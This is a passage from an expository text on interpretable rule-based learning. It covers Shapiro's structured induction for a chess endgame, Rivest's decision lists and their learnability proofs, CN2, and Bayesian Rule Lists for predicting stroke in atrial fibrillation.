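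The worry was partly about safety. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Edinburgh, cites a rolling mill at the Hoogovens steel works, where productivity dropped abruptly in 1975 after the company installed an automated control system. An 18-month study found that the operators did not fully understand the control programs. They stood back until something was clearly going wrong, and by then it was too late to intervene well.

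A master could presumably still have traced one position through Quinlan's tree, test by test, and seen how it reached its result. The tree was also right about every position. But it did not give the master an idea of what the model did as a whole.

An easier version of the endgame shows one reason why. It has only seven attributes and 647 different descriptions, 34 of them lost for Black. ID3's tree for it has 20 leaves, but Gaines puts the same rule into one sentence. Black is lost if the rook, the Black king and the knight are in line, the rook bears on both Black pieces, and two further conditions hold:

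- The Black king is at distance 3 from the knight, or the White king is at distance 1 from it.
- The Black king is at distance 2 or 3 from the rook, or the White king is at distance 1 from it.

A tree can't express "or" directly. It needs a separate branch for each way of meeting the first condition, and it has to repeat the tests for the second condition in each branch. In this tree, those tests appear in three places. With 49 attributes, such repetition can make a fairly simple idea hard to see.

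### Dividing the endgame into named parts

In 1982 Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett published a remedy called structured induction, which they modeled on the way programmers divide a large program into procedures. A chess expert first lists the attributes that seem to decide the result. Any that are too complicated to program become sub-problems with attributes of their own, and the division continues until a programmer can code all the lowest-level attributes. ID3 then works upward, learning a small tree for each sub-problem from the expert's examples. The expert inspects each tree and looks for positions it gets wrong. Once the expert is satisfied, the tree gets a name and serves as a single attribute in the tree above.

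Shapiro's main test was an endgame in which White has a king and a pawn, Black has a king and a rook, and White is to move. The pawn is on a7, one square from becoming a queen. There are 209,718 legal positions, and White wins 129,825 of them. Shapiro knew of no one who had written down complete rules for this endgame, and the masters he consulted thought no one could.

With a queen so close, White should win unless Black can delay the pawn and profit from the delay. The top tree, with the number of positions that each question settles, is:

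1. Can White safely capture the rook? If so, White wins (21,391 positions).
2. Otherwise, does Black have a simple way to delay the promotion of the pawn? If so, White does not win (43,663).
3. Otherwise, does a Black piece control the promotion square? If so, White does not win (36,081).
4. Otherwise, is White in stalemate, with no legal move? If so, White does not win (48).
5. Otherwise, does Black have a delayed skewer? If so, White does not win (101).
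6. Otherwise, White wins (108,434).

In a skewer, the rook checks the king along a line, and when the king steps aside the rook takes the queen behind it. In a delayed skewer, Black first drives the king onto such a line with another check.

The second and fifth questions each have their own tree. The tree for simple delays relies on further trees for threats of checkmate, checks, double attacks, and a White king that blocks its own pawn. There are nine trees on four levels. Shapiro limited each tree to seven attributes, and the trees have 9 to 15 nodes each, including leaves, for a total of 108. He also tried to keep the code for each attribute to one screen. When the code for one attribute grew to 55 lines, he turned that attribute into a sub-problem.

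Almost every tree is shaped like the list above, a single line of questions in which each answer either classifies the position or leads to the next question. Shapiro noticed this shape in an earlier experiment, on king and pawn against king, and thought it might reflect how the expert saw the problem. Trees that ID3 learned without sub-problems looked very different.

The trees could be shorter. The tree for checks tests whether White can safely capture the rook, but the top tree has already covered that case, so the test settles none of the 34,062 positions that reach it. The test is still useful to someone reading that tree alone, because capturing the rook is an obvious reply to a check.

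### Checking the rules

Two students at the University of Illinois, Rob Gordon and Marcel Schoppers, first divided the problem into parts under Shapiro's supervision. By Shapiro's account, all three were far from expert players. Danny Kopec, a US national master and former Scottish champion, then supplied positions in batches of about ninety, chosen to make the rules fail. His 263 positions, some of them duplicates, exposed 23 errors.

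The group built the rules from 325 examples, without knowing the correct result for every position. A complete database of the endgame became available only afterward, and it showed that the rules were wrong in 15 of the 209,718 positions. Shapiro corrected these errors in two hours. He credits a feature that printed a comment for every test, which let him see at a glance which attribute was wrong. Similarly subtle errors had earlier taken about twenty times as long to fix.

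The comparison also revealed an error in the database, which had counted a drawn position as a win for White. The White king is on a3, the pawn on a7, the Black king on a1 and the rook on b8. White can take the rook and promote the pawn, but a new queen or rook leaves Black without a legal move, which is a draw, and a bishop or knight is too weak to win.

Readable rules did not have to be less accurate or slower. In the experiment with king and pawn against king, Shapiro compared his structured rules with 128 trees that ID3 had learned from essentially the same attributes without sub-problems. All of them were correct, and only 36 of the trees ran faster than the structured version.

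### What players made of the rules

The printed comments also served as explanations. In Shapiro's example, the White king is on g8, the pawn on a7, the Black king on c7 and the rook on d4. If the pawn becomes a queen on a8, Black's rook moves to d8, where it attacks both the king and the queen. The queen can take the rook, but the Black king then takes the queen, so White does not win.

The program could print its reasons for this result in three ways. The first was a full trace with 19 nested questions, much like MYCIN's. The second gave the same material but put reasons before conclusions. The third gave only the four facts that mattered, such as the Black king's control of d8, and the conclusions that followed from them. Kopec liked the full trace least and the third version best, and he thought the third would be enough for an expert user.

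This is weak evidence, since Kopec had helped to build the rules and was commenting on one position. Quinlan wrote that each of the nine trees "made sense" to an expert, whereas the single large tree had been totally opaque. Gaines, a computer scientist who redrew the trees in 1995, called them fairly difficult to understand individually and incomprehensible when combined. Both may be right, because a chess player already knows what a skewer is and can treat a named sub-problem as a unit. But both views are personal judgments rather than results of controlled readability tests.

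### Size, attributes and the human contribution

The tree that the masters could not follow has the same format as the San Diego tree, so the format can't be what made the San Diego tree readable. Size is an obvious difference, but a smaller model is not always easier to understand. ASSISTANT, a program from Ivan Bratko's group in Ljubljana, changed ID3's method so that every test had only two outcomes. According to Quinlan, its trees were smaller and more accurate, but people found them less intelligible. He points out that such tests can group unrelated values together, and that a tree may test the same attribute several times. Lists of rules can be just as hard to follow. In 1977 Don Beal solved king and pawn against king with a table of only 48 rules. The table was correct and very fast, but Shapiro describes it as completely opaque.

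The attributes matter as well, and in Shapiro's endgame people supplied them. Gaines tested how much the experts' division into sub-problems had added to the attributes. He gave Shapiro's 36 attributes, without the division into sub-problems, to his own learning program, Induct, which produces general rules with exceptions. Induct's solution was about as small as the structured solution and largely reproduced the upper levels of that solution. Gaines inferred that the experts' knowledge lay mainly in the attributes.

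He is probably right that the attributes account for much of the result, but his experiment can't separate their effect from that of dividing the problem into sub-problems. The experts had invented many of the attributes while working on particular sub-problems. One attribute records whether the White king is in a position for a fork rather than a skewer, a distinction that hardly arises until someone has decided to treat double attacks separately. The attributes were also not enough by themselves, since ID3 had produced opaque trees without the sub-problems. Induct did better partly because its format allows exceptions and avoids some of the repetition that trees require.

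People therefore supplied the attributes, the division, the names and the examples. ID3 ordered the questions, dropped some unnecessary ones, and exposed examples that contradicted each other. This was still a contribution, since nobody had managed to write down the rules of the endgame, but people had already supplied most of what made the result readable.

Stephen Muggleton tried to automate more of this work. Under a person's control, his program Duce proposed its own 13 sub-problems for the same endgame. They contained 553 rules, which Gaines considered at least ten times too many. A later program, CIGOL, invented concepts from raw positions. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) prints a session in which a user enters two illegal positions, each with the two kings on neighboring squares. CIGOL finds a relation that holds between 4 and 5 and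 between 5 and 6, labels it "p39", and prompts the user for a name, and the user types "adjacent".

### Could experts learn the machine's concepts?

One can object that Michie's criterion gives too much weight to what experts already know. Experts learned their present concepts and could learn others, so perhaps they should study a correct tree that looks strange to them.

Michie himself describes a case that seems to support this. In the 1970s Ryszard Michalski's group at the University of Illinois built two sets of rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases. One came from interviews with Barry Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, and the other from a program that learned from 307 diagnosed cases. On 376 new cases, Jacobsen's rules were right 83 percent of the time and the learned rules more than 99 percent. Jacobsen worked hard on his rules and got them to 93 percent, then gave up and adopted the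 program's rules as his reference. But he may not have had to learn any new concepts to do so. Michie knew of no way to choose which attributes a program should measure except to rely on specialists, so the learned rules probably combined familiar observations in new ways. Gaines adds that few others have repeated the result.

In 1983, a computed database showed that a king and two bishops always beat a king and knight, even against a defense that textbooks had considered reliable. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that John Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied this ending, was then tested on it, and had mastered only part of it. Experts can evidently learn from a machine's results where their own concepts had failed, but Roycroft had to describe the play in his own way, and he divided one long solution into five phases.

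In the same project, the researchers then studied king and queen against king and two bishops, which they thought even less accessible. They sent thirteen grandmasters a perfectly played 71-move win and asked them to divide it into phases. Three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public.

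## Rivest's decision lists and the proof that they can be learned

The top tree in Shapiro's pawn endgame is, in Rivest's terms, a decision list with six rules. The San Diego heart-attack tree is a decision list too:

1. If the patient's systolic pressure fell to 91 or below, high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is 62.5 or younger, not high risk.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has sinus tachycardia, high risk.
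4. Otherwise, not high risk.

Rivest proved that a program can learn such lists quickly from a modest number of examples. His paper does not claim that people find lists easy to understand. The closest it comes is describing a list as a "general pattern with exceptions", in which the early rules handle the exceptions and the later ones give the general pattern. Other researchers later claimed that people can easily understand lists. *Privately Learning Decision Lists and a Differentially Private Winnow* (Bun and Fang, 2026), for example, names human interpretability as an attraction of lists, along with expressive power and efficient learning.

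### Rules with at most k literals

Rivest limits the size of each rule but not the number of rules. The class k-DL contains every function that a decision list can compute when each rule tests at most k literals. The San Diego list belongs to 1-DL because each of its rules tests one yes/no attribute.

Allowing more literals makes more functions possible. Take the bolts and nuts from earlier, which fit if both are metric or both are imperial. No list in 1-DL can express this, because its first rule would have to give a single answer for, say, all metric bolts, and only half of those fit their nuts. With two literals per rule it is easy:

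1. If the bolt is metric and the nut is imperial, they don't fit.
2. Otherwise, if the bolt is imperial and the nut is metric, they don't fit.
3. Otherwise, they fit.

Three older formats can be rewritten as k-DL decision lists. A k-DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula joins terms of at most k literals with "or". For example, a swimming pool might let people in free if they are under five, or if they are local residents and over 65. In the equivalent decision list, each term becomes a rule with the answer "free", and the default is "pay".

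A k-CNF formula ("conjunctive normal form") works the other way around, joining clauses with "and", where each clause is an "or" of at most k literals. Suppose the pool lets people into the deep end if they are adults or have an adult with them, and if they can swim or are wearing a life jacket. The list covers the ways to fail:

1. If the person is not an adult and has no adult with them, no.
2. Otherwise, if the person can't swim and has no life jacket, no.
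3. Otherwise, yes.

The third format is a decision tree of depth k, in which no path has more than k tests. Each path to a "yes" leaf is a term with at most k literals, so the list needs one rule for each "yes" leaf, followed by the default "no".

### A false step in one proof

Rivest's Theorem 2 states that k-DL also contains functions that are in neither k-DNF nor k-CNF. His proof relied on prime implicants, which are terms that guarantee a positive answer but no longer do so if any literal is removed. Rivest claimed that if a function has a prime implicant with t literals, no DNF formula whose terms are all shorter can express it. Kohavi and Benson (1993) showed in *Research Note on Decision Lists* that this claim is false.

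Their counterexample is a function of five attributes that has a 3-DNF formula but also a prime implicant with four literals. An example is a door lock that opens by day for anyone with the key and the code, and at night for anyone with the card and the right fingerprint. Its formula has two terms, "day and key and code" and "not day and card and fingerprint". Someone who has all four can open the door at any hour, but with only three of them, there is a time of day when the door may stay shut. The four together are therefore a prime implicant.

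Kohavi and Benson repaired the proof by using essential prime implicants, each of which covers at least one case that no other prime implicant covers. The four-literal term for the lock is not essential, because whoever has all four arrives either by day or at night, and one of the two shorter terms already covers them. Anyone can shorten the terms of a DNF formula to prime implicants without changing the function. The result must include every essential prime implicant, because no other prime implicant covers its special case. Any DNF formula for a function with an essential prime implicant of t literals therefore needs a term at least that long.

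This gave them a stronger theorem than Rivest's. For any number n of attributes above two, they found a function that a list can express with two literals per rule, but that a DNF or CNF formula can express only with a term or clause that mentions all n attributes. For n = 5, the function could describe a committee. The result follows the chair's vote, unless all four other members object, which reverses it. One list for this is:

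- Rules 1 to 4: if the chair votes yes and member A does not object, the motion passes (and the same for B, C and D).
- Rules 5 to 8: if the chair votes no and member A does not object, the motion fails (and the same for B, C and D).
- Rule 9: if the chair votes no, the motion passes.
- Rule 10: otherwise, the motion fails.

The motion passes when the chair votes no and everyone objects, but fails if any one of the five acts differently, so a DNF formula needs a five-literal term for that case. Rivest's theorem was therefore true after all, and his proof that lists can be learned did not depend on it.

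### Hidden conditions in later rules

Under rule 9 of the committee's list, the motion passes if the chair votes no. The rule looks absurd by itself, because when the chair votes no, the motion passes in only one of the 16 ways the other members can act. It gives the right answer because the rules above it have already covered the other 15.

Rivest's own example has the same feature, though less obviously. It uses five attributes:

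1. If x₁ and not x₃, answer 0.
2. Otherwise, if not x₁ and x₂ and x₅, answer 1.
3. Otherwise, if not x₃ and not x₄, answer 1.
4. Otherwise, answer 0.

In the case 00001, only x₅ is true. Rule 1 fails because x₁ is false, rule 2 fails because x₂ is false, and rule 3 applies and gives the answer 1. If a program explained this answer by printing rule 3, it would give "not x₃ and not x₄" as the reason. But those two values do not guarantee the answer, because if x₁ were true, rule 1 would apply and the answer would be 0. Eight of the 32 possible cases meet the condition of rule 3, and four of them get the answer 0.

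The sufficient reason here is "not x₁, not x₃ and not x₄". Rule 2 failed because x₂ was false, but the reason leaves out x₂ because rule 2 would have given the same answer. So a rule's full condition includes the failure of every rule above it that has a different answer, but those failures aren't written in the rule itself.

A doctor could at least try to judge a MYCIN rule on its own, because its author had written it to hold whenever its conditions were met. But to understand the last rule of a twenty-rule decision list, a reader must keep the other nineteen in mind. This dependence on earlier rules gives lists much of their power. The committee's list needs no more than two literals per rule only because each rule relies on those before it.

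### Building a list from examples

Rivest's learning algorithm builds the list from the top. It starts with a sample of cases whose answers are known and a limit k on the size of the rules:

1. If no examples remain, stop.
2. Go through the terms with at most k literals until you reach one whose matching examples all have the same answer. If there is no such term, report that no list in k-DL fits the sample, and stop.
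3. Add that term and that answer to the end of the list.
4. Remove the matching examples and go back to step 1.

The term must match at least one remaining example, or the program would run forever. "True" counts as a term with no literals, and it is the condition of the default rule.

Suppose a library refuses to renew a loan if another reader has reserved the book. Otherwise it renews for staff, refuses other borrowers if the book is overdue, and renews in all remaining cases. The program does not know this policy. It sees five loans, with k = 1:

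| Loan | Reserved | Staff | Overdue | Renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | no |
| B | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | no | yes | no |
| D | no | no | no | yes |
| E | no | yes | no | yes |

Suppose it tries "true" first, then the literals for staff, reserved and overdue, in that order. "True" matches all five loans, which have mixed answers. "Staff" matches B and E, which the library renewed, so the first rule is "if staff, renew". That leaves A, C and D. "Reserved" now matches only A, which gives "if reserved, refuse". "Overdue" matches only C, which gives "if overdue, refuse". "True" matches the remaining loan, D, so the default rule is "renew".

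This list fits all five loans but differs from the library's policy, because it lets staff renew reserved books. No loan in the sample involved both a staff member and a reserved book. If the program had tried "reserved" before "staff", it would have found the exact policy. It therefore settled on this list partly because of the order in which someone happened to enter the attributes.

A choice like this can lead to a wrong list, but it can't leave the program stuck if some list L fits the whole sample. After any number of rounds, L still fits the remaining examples. The first rule in L that matches any of them determines L's answer for every remaining example it matches, because no earlier rule matches any remaining example. Since L is right about all the examples this rule matches, they must have the same answer, so the rule's term passes the test in step 2 and the program can continue.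 Each round removes at least one example, so the number of rounds can't exceed the size of the sample.

In the library example, L could be the true policy. Even after the program chooses "staff" too early, the policy's first rule still matches loan A and remains available. A greedy search for a tree of limited depth has no such guarantee, because a poor first question uses up one of its levels.

If step 2 finds no term, no list in k-DL is consistent with the sample. For example, when k = 1 and the sample is the four combinations of bolt and nut, every literal matches one pair that fits and one that doesn't. The program correctly reports that no list in 1-DL is consistent with the sample.

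Bun and Fang adapted the algorithm for sensitive data, such as medical records, where the decision list might reveal information about one patient. Their version picks each rule partly at random, strongly favoring rules with few errors, so that no single record has much influence on the list. This version needs only slightly more examples than the best methods without this protection.

### How many examples are enough

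A decision list can easily fit a sample if it can be as long as the sample, because a program can turn each example into its own rule. Rivest calls such lists uninteresting and warns that long ones may predict new cases poorly. To analyze how well lists predict new cases, he used a definition of learnability that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had published in 1984.

The user picks an error rate ε and a risk of failure δ. The program receives examples drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution. It must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a function that is wrong on at most a share ε of new cases from the same distribution. A class of functions is polynomially learnable if one algorithm can do this for every function in the class and every distribution, with a number of examples and a running time that grow only polynomially in the number of attributes, 1/ε and 1/δ.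 This became known as "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning.

The greedy algorithm can quickly find a list that fits the sample. What remains is to show that such a list is probably accurate, and for this Rivest borrowed a counting argument from Blumer and colleagues. Call a list bad if its error rate is above ε. The chance that a particular bad list fits one random example is less than 1 − ε, and the chance that it fits m of them is less than (1 − ε)^m. If the class F contains |F| lists, the chance that any bad list fits the whole sample is at most

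|F| · (1 − ε)^m

Because 1 − ε is at most e^(−ε), this is no more than δ once

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|F| + ln(1/δ))

With that many examples, any list that fits is probably a good one, however the program found it.

Ten attributes have 20 literals, so for k = 1 there are 21 terms, including "true". Each term is either missing from the list, paired with 0, or paired with 1, and the terms can come in any order, so there are at most 3²¹ × 21! lists, or about 5 × 10²⁹. For an error rate of 10 percent (ε = 0.1) and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives (68.45 + 3.00)/0.1, or about 715 examples.

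Few examples are enough, despite the large number of possible lists, because the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. Going from 10 to 20 attributes raises the number of possible cases from 1,024 to more than a million, but the bound rises only to 1,621 examples. For any fixed k, the number of terms grows like nᵏ and the bound grows polynomially, which completes the proof.

For small problems the bound is very loose. Ten attributes with two literals per rule give 211 terms and a bound of 11,567 examples, although only 1,024 different cases exist. The count includes separate lists that compute the same function. If the 19 attributes in the San Diego study had all been yes/no measurements, the bound for one-literal rules would have been 1,525 patients, about seven times as many as the researchers had. The theorem is more useful for showing how the need for data grows than for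 deciding how many records a hospital should collect.

The proof also assumes that some list in the class is right about every case. Data on heart-attack patients don't meet this condition, since two people with the same 19 measurements can have different outcomes. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the training examples. The flawed library list does well as long as staff rarely borrow reserved books. If the library buys popular novels and reservations become common, the list will make more errors, even though the policy hasn't changed.

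Much smaller samples are enough if every combination of attribute values is equally likely. Each new literal then matches half of the cases that reach it, so half of all cases stop at the first rule and a quarter at the second. *Testable Testing* (2026) uses this to cut a one-literal list off after log₂(2/ε) rules, or five rules for ε = 0.1. The number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* (2019) extends the idea to longer rules. It proves that one can delete all but a certain number of a list's rules and change few answers. The number kept depends on the length of the rules and the accuracy wanted, but not on the number of attributes. The shorter list would be easier to read, but real cases are seldom spread so evenly, and the deleted rules might be the ones that apply to most patients.

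### Why k has to stay small

The algorithm's running time depends on how many terms it may have to try. With 100 attributes there are 201 terms for k = 1, about 20,000 for k = 2, and 1.3 million for k = 3. Rivest's theorem therefore holds for each fixed k but doesn't cover lists whose rules get longer as the number of attributes grows.

This matters for trees because a large tree may need long rules when rewritten as a list. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains the connection through a measure called rank. A leaf has rank 0. If a node's two branches have different ranks, the node takes the higher one; if the ranks are equal, it takes that rank plus one. The trees of rank 1 are exactly the one-literal lists, which is why the San Diego tree was so easy to rewrite. The bolt-and-nut tree has rank 2. Avrim Blum observed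 that any tree of rank r can be written as a list with at most r literals per rule, and a tree with s leaves has rank at most log₂ s. Rivest's algorithm can therefore learn the function of any 64-leaf tree as a list with at most six literals per rule, however deep the tree is. But if the number of leaves grows with the number of attributes n, the running time is about n to the power log s, which is no longer polynomial.

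There is now strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid this. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, starts from the learning with errors problem, which is to distinguish slightly inaccurate linear equations from random numbers. Much of modern cryptography depends on this problem being hard. If it is as hard as cryptographers commonly assume, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every decision tree with up to n leaves from random examples, even if its output need not be a decision tree. The same proof rules out such an algorithm for k-DNF formulas, and so for k-DL, when k grows even slowly with n. Under the stronger of Vardi's two assumptions, k has to grow only slightly faster than log log n.

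CART is still useful because it only has to find a decent tree for the data at hand, whereas these theorems require success on every tree and every distribution.

### The shortest list is hard to find

The greedy algorithm returns a list that fits the examples but may be longer than necessary. Rivest suggests taking the term that matches the most examples in each round, much as ID3 takes the most informative question. This often helps, but it can also make the list longer than it needs to be. Suppose a nursery school has sent home six of eight children. Three of the six had a fever and the other three had a rash. Four of them, two from each group, also had a cough. The two children who stayed had no symptoms. Three rules are enough: fever, go home; rash, go home; otherwise, stay. But the modified program starts with cough, because it matches four children. It then needs a rule for the child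 who had only a fever, another for the child who had only a rash, and a default, which makes four rules. The list also sends home every child with a cough, which the school may not have intended.

Finding the shortest decision list that fits a sample is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can always do it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Rivest proved that a list that fits the sample can be found quickly, but not that it will be short enough to read quickly.

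The format of the answer affects the difficulty in a less expected way. Suppose a charity pays the fees of students who are poor and have good grades, or who are orphans and live locally. This is a DNF formula with two terms. Finding a two-term formula that fits a sample is NP-hard in general, but the charity's policy is also a list with two literals per rule:

1. If not poor and not an orphan, no.
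2. Otherwise, if not poor and not local, no.
3. Otherwise, if without good grades and not an orphan, no.
4. Otherwise, if without good grades and not local, no.
5. Otherwise, yes.

The greedy algorithm can easily learn this class. Rivest found it "somewhat surprising" that a larger set of possible answers can make learning easier. It does so by giving the program more ways to be right. The drawback is for the reader, since most people would prefer the charity's one sentence to the five rules.

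### Rivest's open problems

One of the four questions at the end of Rivest's paper was whether a program could learn decision lists from positive examples only. A simple case shows that it can't. Suppose a machine has 20 switches and runs at every setting except one. A one-literal list can express this with a rule for each switch that outputs "runs" if the switch differs from its position in the failing setting, and a default of "doesn't run". The program is given only settings at which the machine runs, drawn uniformly from the million or so that exist. After 1,000 examples, more than a million settings could still be the failing one. If half of the new cases are the failing setting, the program will get them wrong unless it makes a very lucky guess. Rejecting many settings wouldn't solve the problem, because the program would then be wrong about the ones that work.

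Rivest also asked whether a program could take examples one at a time and efficiently keep an updated list that fits all of them. Later work mostly took up a related task, in which the program predicts each case before it is given the answer, and the aim is to make few mistakes overall. Winnow, a well-known method for this task, learns a weighted vote, and any decision list can be written as one. The library's policy, for example, can be written by giving "reserved" a weight of −8, "staff" +4 and "overdue" −2, adding 1, and renewing if the total is positive. Each weight is larger in size than all the later numbers together, so the first rule that applies decides the result. According to Bun and Fang, the number of mistakes Winnow makes on a list of r rules grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes, but exponentially with r. Winnow doesn't quite answer Rivest's question, because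 it produces a set of weights instead of a list and need not fit every earlier example.

Rivest also asked whether decision lists can be learned from "noisy" examples, some of which have the wrong answer. One clerical error can mislead the greedy algorithm. If someone had recorded loan E as refused, "staff" would have matched one renewal and one refusal, and the algorithm would have passed over it. Angluin and Laird had introduced a model in which each answer is flipped at random with a fixed probability. *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise* (2026) recounts that Kearns then showed how to make any algorithm tolerate such noise if it uses the data only through averages. This led to polynomial-time algorithms for learning weighted votes under any distribution of cases. Since a list in k-DL is a weighted vote over terms, these algorithms can learn it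 too, for fixed k. So the answer to Rivest's question is yes, at least for purely random errors, although the learned model may not be a list that anyone can read.

The remaining question concerned examples with missing attribute values, such as a patient record without a blood pressure reading. A list fits such an example only if it gives the right answer whatever the missing values are. Servedio mentions several later studies of learning from partial information, but says that the theory for complete examples is richer and more developed.

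### A few relevant attributes among many

A fifth problem, which has attracted more attention than some of Rivest's own, is how to learn a short decision list quickly from few examples when there are many attributes. Suppose a laboratory reports 1,000 yes/no results for each patient, and a list of five one-literal rules and a default gives the right diagnosis. By the counting formula, 452 examples are enough for 10 percent error and 95 percent confidence, if the program can find a list of that size that fits them. But there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ lists of that size, far too many to try one by one. The greedy algorithm is fast but may return a much longer list, and the bound for one-literal lists of any length is about 154,000 examples.

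An "attribute-efficient" algorithm would need few examples and little time. According to *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*, Blum asked in 1990 whether one exists for decision lists, and Valiant raised the question again in 1998. Valiant connected it to how people learn from little data when most of what they notice is irrelevant.

The best-known advance is an algorithm by Klivans and Servedio which, according to *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning of Decision Lists and Parities*, learns a list of r rules over n attributes from about 2^(r^(1/3)) · log n examples in about n^(r^(1/3)) time, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponents. It was the first method to keep both the number of examples and the running time below exponential in r, but neither is polynomial. *Attribute-Efficient Learning and Weight-Degree Tradeoffs for Polynomial Threshold Functions* later reduced the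 number of mistakes for programs that can run for a long time. It also proved that, for one particular list, any weighted vote over small groups of attributes needs very large weights, which limits what this approach can achieve.

The problem seems to be still open after the many AI-generated proofs of 2026. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an internal OpenAI model as of October 7, includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and 39 other groups of results in theoretical computer science, but none on learning decision lists attribute-efficiently.

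## A decision list for predicting strokes

Rivest's algorithm works only if a single decision list fits every example, which is rarely true of medical records. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) adapted decision lists to such data. Rivest was concerned with learnability, but Clark and Niblett wanted rules that an expert could check and that an expert system could use in its explanations. Niblett's earlier work with Shapiro on structured induction had a similar aim.

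CN2 builds its list from the top, as Rivest's algorithm does, but accepts rules with exceptions. To find a rule, it starts with an empty condition and adds one test at a time, keeping the best few candidates at each stage. It ranks them by ID3's information measure and rejects any whose mix of classes could easily be due to chance. On a Ljubljana hospital's records of 148 patients with suspected cancer, the strictest version produced about eight short rules and classified 82 percent of new patients correctly. An older type of rule learner, designed to fit its examples perfectly, used about six times as many tests and got 76 percent right.

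Clark and Niblett admitted that the hidden conditions in later rules make a list harder to understand. In response, Clark and Boswell's *Rule Induction with CN2* introduced a version of CN2 with unordered rules, each of which must be tested against all the examples. The unordered version was on average 2 percentage points more accurate over twelve data sets, but produced about twice as many rules.

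Clark and Boswell also fixed a weakness in how CN2 scored rules. A rule that matched five cases, all of one class, scored higher than a rule that matched 1,001 cases, all but one of the same class. They replaced the score with (n + 1)/(N + k), where N is the number of cases matched, n is the number of those in the predicted class and k is the number of classes. With two classes, the new score is 85.7 percent for the first rule and 99.8 percent for the second.

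### Seven lines for a doctor

In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, blood clots can form in the heart and travel to the brain. Doctors estimate a patient's risk of stroke with a score called CHADS₂. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for an earlier stroke or similar event. In *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) set out to build an alternative that was learned from data and just as easy to use.

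They took insurance records from Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes. The records covered 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, of whom 1,786 (14 percent) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The attributes were age, sex, and the presence or absence of 4,146 drugs and medical conditions in each patient's earlier history. Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists, produced this list, with a 95 percent interval for each risk:

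1. If the patient has hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) and is over 60, the risk of stroke is 58.9% (53.8–63.8%).
2. Otherwise, if the patient has a cerebrovascular disorder, 47.8% (44.8–50.7%).
3. Otherwise, if the patient has had a transient ischemic attack, or "mini-stroke", 23.8% (19.5–28.4%).
4. Otherwise, if a carotid artery is blocked or narrowed, without infarction (tissue death), 15.8% (12.2–19.6%).
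5. Otherwise, if the patient has had an altered state of consciousness and is over 60, 16.0% (12.2–20.2%).
6. Otherwise, if the patient is 70 or younger, 4.6% (3.9–5.4%).
7. Otherwise, 8.7% (7.9–9.6%).

Suppose a 76-year-old woman has high blood pressure, diabetes, a narrowed carotid artery and a mini-stroke three years ago. She has no paralysis and no recorded cerebrovascular disorder, so the first two rules don't apply. The third applies because of her mini-stroke, and it puts her estimated risk at 23.8 percent. The list stops at the first matching rule, so her narrowed artery, which would have matched rule 4, doesn't affect the estimate. Neither do her blood pressure and diabetes, although they would contribute two points to her CHADS₂ score of five out of six.

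### How the program found the list

The program first collected every condition made of one or two attributes, such as "hemiplegia and over 60", and dropped the rare ones, which left about 2,200. It then had to choose a few of these and put them in order.

A Bayesian method assigns each possible list a prior, which is its probability before the outcomes are seen, and multiplies it by the probability of those outcomes given the list. The prior was higher for lists with few rules and short conditions. The probability of having m rules before the default was proportional to 3ᵐ/m!, which is 4.5 for three rules and about 1 for six. The probability for each length was also divided among all the lists of that length. Because there are vastly more long lists than short ones, any particular long list had a much lower prior and had to fit the records much better to end up more probable than a short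 one.

To measure the fit, the method treats every possible risk for a group as equally likely beforehand. The probability of the outcomes in a group with s strokes and h patients without a stroke is then

s! · h! / (s + h + 1)!

Suppose that five of ten patients had strokes. If all ten are in one group, their outcomes have a probability of 1/2,772. A rule that separates the five stroke patients from the others creates two groups with a probability of 1/6 each, or 1/36 together, which is 77 times as high. A useless rule that splits the ten into one group with two strokes among four patients and another with three among six gives 1/4,200. This is lower than the probability with no rule, even before the prior penalizes the longer list.

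There were far too many lists to score them all, so the program moved from one list to another in small steps. At each step it proposed adding, removing or moving one condition. It usually accepted changes that made the list more probable and sometimes accepted others. After 50,000 steps or more, it had a large sample of lists, in which the probable ones appeared most often. It then calculated the sample's average number of rules and average length of condition, and picked the most probable list close to both. The risk printed beside each rule is (s + 1)/(s + h + 2), the formula Clark and Boswell had used to score rules with two classes.

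This search can undo an early mistake, which a greedy program can't do. Letham and colleagues tested it on finished games of tic-tac-toe. Eight rules, one for each way to get three X's in a row, identify every win for X. Their program found all eight and made no errors, while CART was right 90 percent of the time. *Directional Decision Lists* (Goessling and Kang, 2015) shows that a greedy list learner goes wrong on the same games by starting with the wins for O, because those rules improve the fit faster at first. It then gets stuck trying to describe the draws.

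### Accuracy against other models

Letham and colleagues compared the models by five-fold cross-validation. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a patient who had a stroke above one who did not, the same measure as in Minitab's heart-disease example. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| CHA₂DS₂-VASc (an extension of CHADS₂) | 0.677 |
| CART | 0.704 |
| CHADS₂ | 0.721 |
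| Support vector machine | 0.753 |
| Single rule list | 0.756 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
| Random forest (500 trees) | 0.774 |
| Average over the sampled rule lists | 0.775 |

The single list predicted strokes better than CHADS₂ and CART, and nearly as well as models that are much harder to read. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists did slightly better, but Letham and colleagues point out that the averaged model is no longer interpretable. Researchers disagree about whether readable models usually perform nearly as well as less readable ones.

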